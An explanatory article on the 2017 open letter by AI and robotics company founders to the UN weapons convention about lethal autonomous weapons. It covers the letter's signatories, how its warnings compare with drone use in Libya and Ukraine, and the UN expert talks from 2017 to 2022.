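# The 2017 open letter to the UN on lethal autonomous weapons

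## The 2017 letter: its origin, text and signatories

In August 2017, 116 founders of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics companies published *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. They included Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The founders warned that lethal autonomous weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare" and begged governments to find protection against them. The treaty's members had created a group of experts on these weapons eight months earlier. The group's first meeting was due to open on the day the letter came out, but there was no money to hold it because several states had not paid their dues.

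### The weapons and the treaty

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system", or LAWS, and campaigners call it a "killer robot". The term covers an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who match a description. It excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles aimed at targets chosen by a person, because a human decides what they hit. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), an earlier appeal by AI researchers, uses these examples to make the distinction. It is hosted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

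In 2017 governments had no agreed definition, and the founders did not offer one. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts, in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), provisionally described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It added that a system still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets. That covers the quadcopter, whose owner has specified what kind of person to look for and left the rest to the machine. The treaty's members agreed on the basic elements of a definition only on 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported.

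The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it is meant to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The main text contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that do. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention, 111 of which have accepted the protocol on blinding lasers.

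Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, because states agreed to it before any army was known to have used them. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts a less tidy history than this suggests. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter in 1986, when most governments considered such lasers science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on what the lasers did to the eye and whether the law already forbade them. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the coming conference was likely to require consensus, so a single determined opponent could have blocked it.

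In spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser as a way to injure an enemy's eyes, and an American manufacturer was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the US Secretary of Defense announced his support for a prohibition. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Range-finders and other military lasers remained legal, and many governments stressed that they had wanted something stricter.

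The protocol took nine years from the first proposal, and it passed because the one state that opposed it changed its mind. Under the consensus rule, CCW parties decide only when no party objects, so one state can block what all the others want. In the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the parties expressly applied the rule to the expert group on autonomous weapons. The rule was still affecting results in November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties failed that month to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

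### From Buenos Aires to Melbourne

The founders' letter was the second of its kind. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped to organise both letters. *Killer robots* (2017), his university's press release for the second letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes him as a key organiser.

In the first letter, released on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, AI and robotics researchers argued that autonomous weapons would spread because they don't require the expensive, hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons do. Every significant military power could mass-produce them, and in time they would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The researchers called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with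 machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but worried that it would also make going to war easier. They called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the idea that people must keep enough control over a weapon to judge each use of force and answer for it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, later reported a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

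States had been holding informal talks on the subject in Geneva since 2014. In December 2016, at the CCW's fifth review conference (parties hold one about every five years), they made the talks formal. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records their decision to set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties, which would meet for ten days in 2017 with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India in the chair. Walsh credited the 2015 letter with pushing the issue up the UN's agenda. The letter may have helped, but the parties had already agreed in November 2013 to start discussing these weapons. The press release also describes the 2016 decision as a unanimous one by 123 nations, but 123 was the number of parties to the treaty, and 89 of them took part in the conference. Russia took part and openly opposed the new group, then chose not to block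 it.

The conference had set two possible dates for the group's first session: April 2017 if the funds were in place by 1 March, and otherwise 21 to 25 August. New UN accounting rules required the money to be available 90 days before any meeting, which meant 23 May for the August session. On 30 May Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, who was to chair that year's meeting of the parties, announced that the August session was cancelled for lack of funds. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), Brazil accounted for 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties and had last paid its CCW share in 2010.

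The sums owed were small. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017) put the debts to three such treaties at almost $1 million that spring. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum, in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars" and that the public should be angry.

The cancellation had been public for almost twelve weeks when Walsh released the founders' letter in Melbourne, on the date when the session should have opened. He released it at the start of that year's IJCAI, where he sat on the conference committee. Some accounts date the release to 20 August and others to 21 August, mostly because of time zones. Fortune's website published Morris's *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (2017) on the afternoon of the 20th in New York, when it was already the 21st in Melbourne.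 Even the group's November session was uncertain at that point, as Human Rights Watch noted two days later in *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017).

Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a second letter to show that industry shared the researchers' concern and to add impetus to the UN talks. He collected the signatures himself. The Future of Life Institute, which had checked signatures and managed the list in 2015, did less this time. It put the letter and the university's press release on its website, where it told companies that wanted to sign to write to Walsh. It also ran an article by a staff writer, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), which credited Walsh with organising and announcing the letter.

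### What the founders wrote

The letter is thirteen sentences long. The founders begin by saying that, "as companies" building technologies that others may repurpose for weapons, they feel "especially responsible in raising this alarm". They welcome the creation of the expert group and offer it technical advice from their researchers and engineers. The offer was useful because, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018), only a few delegations had technical experts in AI or robotics.

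The signatories then commend Gill's appointment and urge the parties to work hard to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects. They regret that the meeting was cancelled because a small number of states had failed to pay, and they urge the parties to "double their efforts" in November.

The signatories' warning is five sentences long. They write that lethal autonomous weapons threaten to become the third revolution in warfare, and that they will allow armed conflict on a greater scale than ever and at speeds beyond human comprehension. Despots and terrorists could use the weapons against innocent people, they warn, and hackers could make them behave "in undesirable ways". They add that there is little time to act, and that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close."

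Some of the 2017 letter's text came from the researchers' 2015 open letter, which had already used the phrase "third revolution" and named the first two as gunpowder and nuclear arms. The founders left out those two examples and the argument about cheap mass production, which was the most concrete part of the earlier case. They added the warnings about hacking and the speed of combat.

In the last sentence, the founders implore the parties "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not contain the words "ban" or "prohibit", or the phrase "meaningful human control". A government could respond with a prohibition, rules on how armies may use the weapons, or a voluntary code. The founders also make no promises about what their own companies will build.

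In its press release, the university went further than the letter, writing that the founders were urging the UN to address these weapons and "ban their use internationally". It also quoted several people who wanted a ban. Walsh supported one like those on chemical weapons. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed as the founder of Bayesian Logic, wanted a treaty. Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, the first person to sign, said that the development of these weapons "should be banned on an international scale". Most coverage followed the press release. Conn and IEEE Spectrum both mentioned a ban in their headlines, and Bhandari (2017), writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, reported a call for a treaty to ban killer robots. Morris noticed the difference and described the letter itself as "more circumspect", although his headline announced a call for a total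 ban.

Musk had already backed a ban by signing the 2015 letter. For a founder who signed only in 2017, the signature is evidence of alarm and support for urgent talks, but of nothing more specific. Even Gariepy, who wanted a ban, told IEEE Spectrum that he could not identify any technical feature that both marked the step to full autonomy and was simple for an outsider to audit. He put more hope in fail-safes that would trace each use of force to the person who authorised it. The 2017 letter's softer request may have made it easier to recruit signatories, and it suited the forum, since only 19 of the treaty's 123 parties had called for a ban.

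### Who signed

Besides Musk, Suleyman and Russell, the best-known signatories at release were Yoshua Bengio of Element AI in Canada and Jürgen Schmidhuber of Nnaisense in Switzerland, both pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The robot makers included Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots in Denmark and Jerome Monceaux of Aldebaran in France, which built the humanoid robot Pepper. About a quarter of the people on the first list gave a US company as their affiliation. Many of the rest ran young firms in fields unrelated to warfare, such as prosthetic hands, waste sorting and automated coffee bars. According to the press release, the signatories' companies employed tens of thousands of researchers, roboticists and engineers and were worth billions of dollars. Musk's two companies presumably accounted for much of that.

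The large arms makers did not sign the letter. Morris's article, which the World Economic Forum republished as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons*, named four of them, Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems, among the firms with autonomous weapons or their precursors on sale or in development. They were absent partly because the letter came from founders, which mostly excluded companies whose founders died long ago. That does not explain why the founders of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook did not sign either, even though Google owned DeepMind.

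In May 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named six countries whose armed forces already used weapons with some autonomy: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. No Israeli or South Korean company signed the letter, but two founders from China and three from Russia did.

Several different totals circulate, partly because people kept signing and partly because not everyone counted the same thing.

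| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 116 founders, 26 countries | University press release | People, at release |
| Nearly 100 companies, 26 countries | Conn | Companies, at release |
| 126 founders, 28 countries | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | People, as of 25 August 2017 |
| 110 signatures | Future of Life Institute | Entries on a later, longer list |

The letter as first released lists about 115 names in 89 entries, many of which are for two or more co-founders. One Indian founder is listed twice. On 25 August, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots raised its figure in *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* after new signatures had come in. The new signatories included Hassabis and the first from Latvia and New Zealand.

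The Future of Life Institute's page for *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) names about 137 people in 110 entries. Founders who share an entry are counted once, so the figure of 110 does not mean that the number of signatories fell. The names include Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who was not on the first list, and Alain Garnier, a French founder who had sold an earlier company to Thales. That sale is about the closest link between the signatories and the big arms makers.

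## The letter's warning compared with events since 2017

The founders made six predictions in their warning but explained almost none of them. The reasoning has to come from the longer arguments that researchers and campaigners were already making. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American a week after the 2015 open letter, campaigners warned that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a conflict without any human decision. Evidence can support or undermine the mechanism behind each prediction.

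| Prediction | How it would happen | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms | Machines take over the choice of targets and armies reorganise around them | Weapons that choose their own targets decide campaigns | Autonomy stays an accessory to piloted drones |
| War at greater scale | No weapon needs its own pilot, so a few people can launch many | Attacks grow much faster than the crews behind them | Every strike still needs a crew |
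| War too fast to follow | Machines on both sides react to each other before anyone can step in | Fighting escalates without a human order | People still set the pace |
| Use by despots and terrorists | Cheap parts and software replace trained soldiers | Attacks on civilians, or use by armed groups | Only advanced armies can make the weapons work |
| Hacking | An intruder alters the software or deceives the sensors | A weapon turns on its owner or on bystanders | Weapons stay secure in heavy use |
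| A box that is hard to close | One side gains an advantage and its rivals copy it | Armies copy the weapons and none gives them up | States agree on limits after use has begun, and keep to them |

News reports about AI in war often confuse three uses of software. Software can suggest targets to a person, who decides whether to attack. It can steer a drone over the last stretch towards a target that a person has chosen. It can also choose the target itself, and only then is the drone a lethal autonomous weapon.

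### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely discussed candidate was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter built by the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area, then dives at a target with an explosive charge. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's Government of National Accord fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely operated combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

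The "or" makes it impossible to tell from this passage which aircraft hit which convoy. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack in its account of the fighting. It mentioned "significant casualties", which a news article reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook took to be Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, however, the phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel's sources for this part of its report included confidential military sources, think-tank papers and social media commentary.

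A person can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, so finding one on a battlefield doesn't show how it was used. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021), STM denied that the drone could attack on its own. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, instead described it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) as able to select and attack people using machine learning. He too noted that the panel never said for certain that an unsupervised drone had killed anyone. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence of an autonomous killing. It is better evidence that such weapons spread, because the panel listed Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 as a breach of a UN arms embargo.

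### AI guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, most of it about drones that a person aims. The pilot of a typical short-range attack drone watches live video from its camera, which radio jamming can cut off. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target and the software steers the drone into it even if the signal fails. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of this technique to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys far behind the front. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's finding that Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data and raised the odds of a hit three- or four-fold.

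These drones do not meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon because the pilot has chosen what to hit. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described Ukraine's use of AI as partial, improving particular functions without making whole systems autonomous. It also found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, which is a good reason to be careful with official statements about autonomous drones.

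The Hornet is harder to classify because sources describe its autonomy differently. It is an American-made polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan, and it costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Citing a single defence source, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Her article also cites a reference work that credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", but RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) calls it semi-autonomous.

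Whether the Hornet is a lethal autonomous weapon depends on who picks the target. It is one if it flies to a stretch of road with no connection and dives at the first truck it recognises, but it is a piloted drone with good guidance if a soldier watching the video approves the truck. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the drone's cameras pick up a target at 300 to 500 metres, after which it can dive by itself, but that fits either description. RSIS notes that the guidance removes the need for a radio link, though the drone may still have one, so this doesn't show who picks the target.

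### Reports of fully autonomous attacks

The best-documented case dates from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. They believe it was then meant to find its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, by comparing its camera images with what it had learned in training.

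Physical evidence supports this. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six gave off no radio signals. They carried Jetson Orin minicomputers made by the American chip company Nvidia. The minicomputer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images it used to navigate and, they said, the code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

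Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The drone was looking for tanks, though, and the people died because it failed to clear a building, not because it selected them.

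A Ukrainian test from about mid-2024 would go further, if the account of it is accurate, because the machines would have chosen human targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026 at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), ten quadcopters went to the front in a fully autonomous mode, and piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". But the claim rests on one drone maker's account, and the deaths were inferred from the later flight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such systems, according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the test as established,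 but the evidence is too weak for that.

International organisations have been more cautious. On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that neither organisation had confirmed any use of such weapons in battle. Yet that same month, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality". The two statements may differ because the ICRC's definition also covers weapons that attack objects.

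In November the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that activists say armed drones able to strike independently have been used "in some select instances" but have not been widely deployed. Activists have reason to stress the danger, so their concession carries some weight. But if most of those 10,000 Hornet drones picked their own targets, widespread deployment has already happened.

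### Revolution, scale and speed

Drones have greatly changed the war in Ukraine. RSIS describes a front line that short-range drones have turned into a static "kill zone", where they have almost entirely replaced attack helicopters for strikes. It also counts 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by longer-range drones in May 2026, when Russia recorded its first net loss of territory in years. The timing suggests a link, but one month can't prove much because many other factors affect a war. Most of this change came from piloted drones or from AI that carries out a human's choice. If this is a revolution on the level of gunpowder, it is so far one in cheap drones, which autonomy makes harder to jam.

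The founders' prediction about scale, that machines would multiply what a few soldiers could do, has held up better, again without full autonomy. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian software lets a group of drones divide tasks among themselves while a person selects the area and authorises the attack. It cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three. Ukrainian sources say it has been used in more than a hundred missions, usually with three to eight drones. A prohibition limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not prevent much of this increase in scale.

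None of these cases supports the letter's claim about speed. In Zaporizhzhia, people launched the drones in waves along programmed routes, and in the 2024 test, a person chose the moment and the place. Small Wars Journal warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield, in which automated forces escalate against each other as trading programs sometimes do in financial markets. That would require autonomous weapons on both sides to react to one another, and there is no documented example of this.

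### Misuse, hacking and Pandora's box

The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers trade it widely. Price and export controls are therefore weak barriers, as the 2015 letter's argument about cheap mass production implied. Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been testing the drones on civilian objects such as gas-station pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. This is close to what the founders feared from despots. There is no comparable evidence of a terrorist group using a weapon that selects its own targets. An improvised bomb or an ordinary piloted drone is probably still easier for such a group.

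There is also no documented case of somebody hacking an autonomous weapon and turning it against others. Autonomy may even remove one means of attack, because an intruder cannot connect in flight to a drone that has no antenna. The founders' worry still has some basis, because the Russian module was unencrypted and anyone who obtained it before launch could presumably have altered its targets too. Cutting the radio link also does not prevent someone from deceiving the camera.

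The letter also warned that autonomous weapons were a Pandora's box that would be hard to close once opened. Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that select their own targets, because jamming defeats piloted drones and pilots have become prime targets. An article in Small Wars Journal predicts that the pressure will spread, since an army that sees a rival gain from full autonomy will find it hard to hold back. Nasu is also pessimistic. He argues that a weapons treaty works only where states share a political interest and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit.

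However, the precedents Walsh gave IEEE Spectrum in 2017 include the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, both of which armies had used on a large scale before most states renounced them. The founders wrote only that Pandora's box would be "hard to close", which is about right on the evidence so far. They also wrote that there was not long to act, and if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, governments had about seven years.

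### Objections to restricting the weapons

Some critics think autonomy could save civilian lives. An artillery shell hits whatever is beneath it, whereas a drone with a camera can check first. Kramer reports that some experts would therefore require future weapons to carry AI. Nasu asks why a drone that picks out soldiers should be less humane than long-range artillery that hits everyone in the area. He adds that commanders can limit such drones to areas where they expect no civilians. The software's inability to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle would then matter much less.

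Whether an autonomous drone is safer depends on what it replaces. It may well be safer than artillery, but in Ukraine it often replaces a drone whose pilot is watching the target and can turn away. Nasu concedes that image recognition may fail to recognize soldiers who are unconscious or too badly hurt to drop their weapons, and the law forbids attacking them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their designers did not foresee, which makes it hard for a commander to judge the risk beforehand. Nasu's argument is a good case for limiting where and when armies use these weapons, but a weaker one against any new rules, unless existing law already imposes those limits, as some governments maintain.

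A second complaint is that the category is too vague to prohibit. An anti-personnel mine needs no human decision at the moment someone steps on it, so it is an autonomous weapon "in the sense that it explodes", as a French researcher puts it in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). A New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database observes that "killer robot" brings to mind the Terminator, and that nothing close to it exists in Ukraine. Defining the weapon by its function, as the CCW parties have begun to do, resolves most of this vagueness, because it excludes science fiction and allows the mine to be left to the rules that already cover it. The Hornet remains difficult to classify, because two identical drones can fall on different sides of the line depending on whether a soldier approved the target.

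The objection about verification is the hardest to answer, and Gariepy had largely conceded it in 2017. A software update can now turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight, so an inspector would learn very little by counting drones in a warehouse. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may also leave behind no operator logs or video.

In the Zaporizhzhia investigation, experts worked out from missing antennas, a processor and some code that no person had made the final choice. But they did so after three people had died, and with the help of a module that Russia had neglected to encrypt, so a more careful army would leave less evidence. The fail-safes that Gariepy proposed would give investigators more evidence. He also thought that shared opposition to fighting wars this way could put pressure on governments even without a ban. Both ideas would help most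 with armies that want to be seen obeying the law.

### The makers' responsibility

The founders felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons, and this has since happened. Nvidia describes the computer found in the Russian drones as a consumer-grade product for "students, developers and startups", and Ukraine built its guidance software on AI models that anyone could obtain.

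Other companies set out to make weapons. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, developed its guidance and targeting system in-house. According to Rozouvan, a NATO official confirmed that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded the company. Schmidt did not sign the 2017 letter, but he comes from the same industry as its signatories. His company is supplying a country that is defending itself against an invasion, and the letter does not address whether that is irresponsible.

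Castellanos-Jankiewicz would go much further and make companies liable for the weapons they build. He objects that the expert group's 2026 text assigns them no responsibility. Liability seems fairer for a firm like Perennial Autonomy, which designed a targeting system and knew its purpose, than for the maker of a general-purpose computer that reached Russia through resellers. Most of the companies behind the letter, whose products included prosthetic hands and coffee bars, were much more like the computer maker.

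## The UN talks from 2017 to 2023

Britain rejected a ban in the same month that the letter came out. A Ministry of Defence spokesperson said that existing international law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons and that people would always control British ones, according to *Britain fights for right to field ‘killer robots’*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that draws on the Telegraph. The British government had already said much the same in 2015, in a statement quoted in Alphr's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts pen letter to the UN*.

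The Ministry of Defence (2017) gave its reasons that December in a letter to two campaign groups. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The ministry argued that a lethal autonomous weapon could do neither, so it would very probably be illegal already. But it defined such a weapon as one that understands a commander's broader intent and can choose its own course of action. A drone that only looks for propane tanks, like the Russian one in Zaporizhzhia, would fall outside that definition. The Society for Computers and Law's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects that this "overly demanding" definition lets the ministry avoid the question of human control over simpler weapons.

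The Dutch government responded more favourably. The parliament's foreign affairs committee had asked it to respond to the letter, so the founders' text was included in the Dutch parliamentary papers. The foreign minister, Bert Koenders, replied on 25 October in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2017). He shared the founders' disappointment about the cancelled August session and rejected in advance any weapon outside meaningful human control. He also thought the founders were right not to ask for a specific measure such as a moratorium, because states still disagreed so much about definitions. Because the founders' request was so mild, a government could easily agree with it without changing its policy.

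### The first meeting

Brazil paid its debts later in 2017, and the expert group finally met from 13 to 17 November, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) counted 86 participating countries. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her account is a campaigner's, but it is one of the most detailed.

Campaigners cited the founders' letter at the meeting. Human Rights Watch (2017) called it "consistent with the call for a ban" and told delegates to listen to "these true experts". Hunt, speaking for Mines Action Canada, wrongly said that the founders had called for a pre-emptive ban. Wareham's report does not mention any government citing the letter, and neither do the accounts by Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which cover the opening day and the debate on next steps.

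The founders' offer of technical advice was more successful, although there is no evidence that Gill chose his experts because of it. Two signatories, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, spoke on the first day's panel, along with Sean Legassick of DeepMind. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Russia argued that lethal autonomous weapons were still far off. The panellists replied that armies could already deploy crude ones, and that only weapons able to obey the law were far off. Legassick said that no weapon should operate without human control. Wareham reported this as DeepMind's support for a ban, which went further than the letter Suleyman had signed.

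Brazil, Iraq and Uganda backed a ban during the week, bringing the number of supporters to 22. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) records that China, Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the United States did not yet want the group to work towards any concrete result. China complained that some delegates were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys. Peru answered that the subject wasn't that complicated.

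The group's report, adopted on the Friday evening, affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and recommended ten more days of talks in 2018 under the same mandate. China had asked to delete the paragraph on humanitarian law but accepted it after many states defended it. Human Rights Watch had wanted at least four weeks of meetings in 2018 and a finished treaty by the end of 2019. Gill told delegates that, speaking for his own country, he shared their disappointment at the report's lack of ambition.

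### The eleven guiding principles

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would keep the critical functions of these weapons, selecting and attacking targets, under human control. The group did not adopt the proposal. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it alongside weaker options and records the group's agreement on ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the full list that November.

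*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reproduces the text of the principles. The first restates that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The second, probably the most important, is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Other principles require a responsible chain of human command and a legal check on every new weapon. Under another, which comes close to the founders' warnings, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

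The principles have no legal force. The group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", no state had to ratify them, and several are only requests that governments consider something. According to the British campaign group Article 36 (2019), France and Germany soon presented the principles as "a political declaration". This made their 2017 proposal a partial success, but they had wanted a declaration that went beyond what every party already accepted.

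The principle added in 2019 shows how the consensus rule worked. Most states used the term "human control" for what people must keep over a weapon, and the group had used it in earlier reports. Australia and the United States objected that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things. The United States preferred "human judgement", since its own military directive requires "appropriate levels" of it. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom suggested compromise terms such as human supervision, involvement and authority.

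None of these was adopted. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at American insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and others. The new principle refers to "human–machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use is legal. The group adopted this wording because it left open how much control people must keep. A government that wants a person to approve every target can accept it, and so can one that thinks careful testing before deployment is enough.

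The American objection had some merit, since "control" is vague. A soldier may control a weapon by approving each shot or merely by choosing where to launch it. A majority would normally define a vague term, but under the consensus rule the majority could not even keep the word "control". Russia caused similar frustration at a late-night session that August by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons.

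### From the 2021 review conference to the 2023 report

The principles were the last substantive agreement for more than three years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2020 round ended in April 2021 without a substantive report. The group then held three sessions between August and December 2021 but could not agree on conclusions or recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference, which opened five days after the last session. The chair could only attach his own summary.

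The review conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Its decision, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), gave the group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of existing protocols. Supporters of a treaty could point to the mention of protocols, which are binding, while opponents could point to the word "possible" and to the consensus rule, which the decision repeated.

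The group had ten days of meetings, but it met only informally for the last three days of its March session and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July. It discussed the proposals in formal meetings on 25 and 26 July, then spent the rest of the week on its report. Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, had submitted a complete draft of a sixth CCW protocol. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted a set of principles and good practices instead.

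The 2022 report lists the competing options without choosing between them. Its main conclusions, both already true before the group existed, are that states are responsible for unlawful acts involving these weapons and that the people who plan and carry out attacks must obey humanitarian law.

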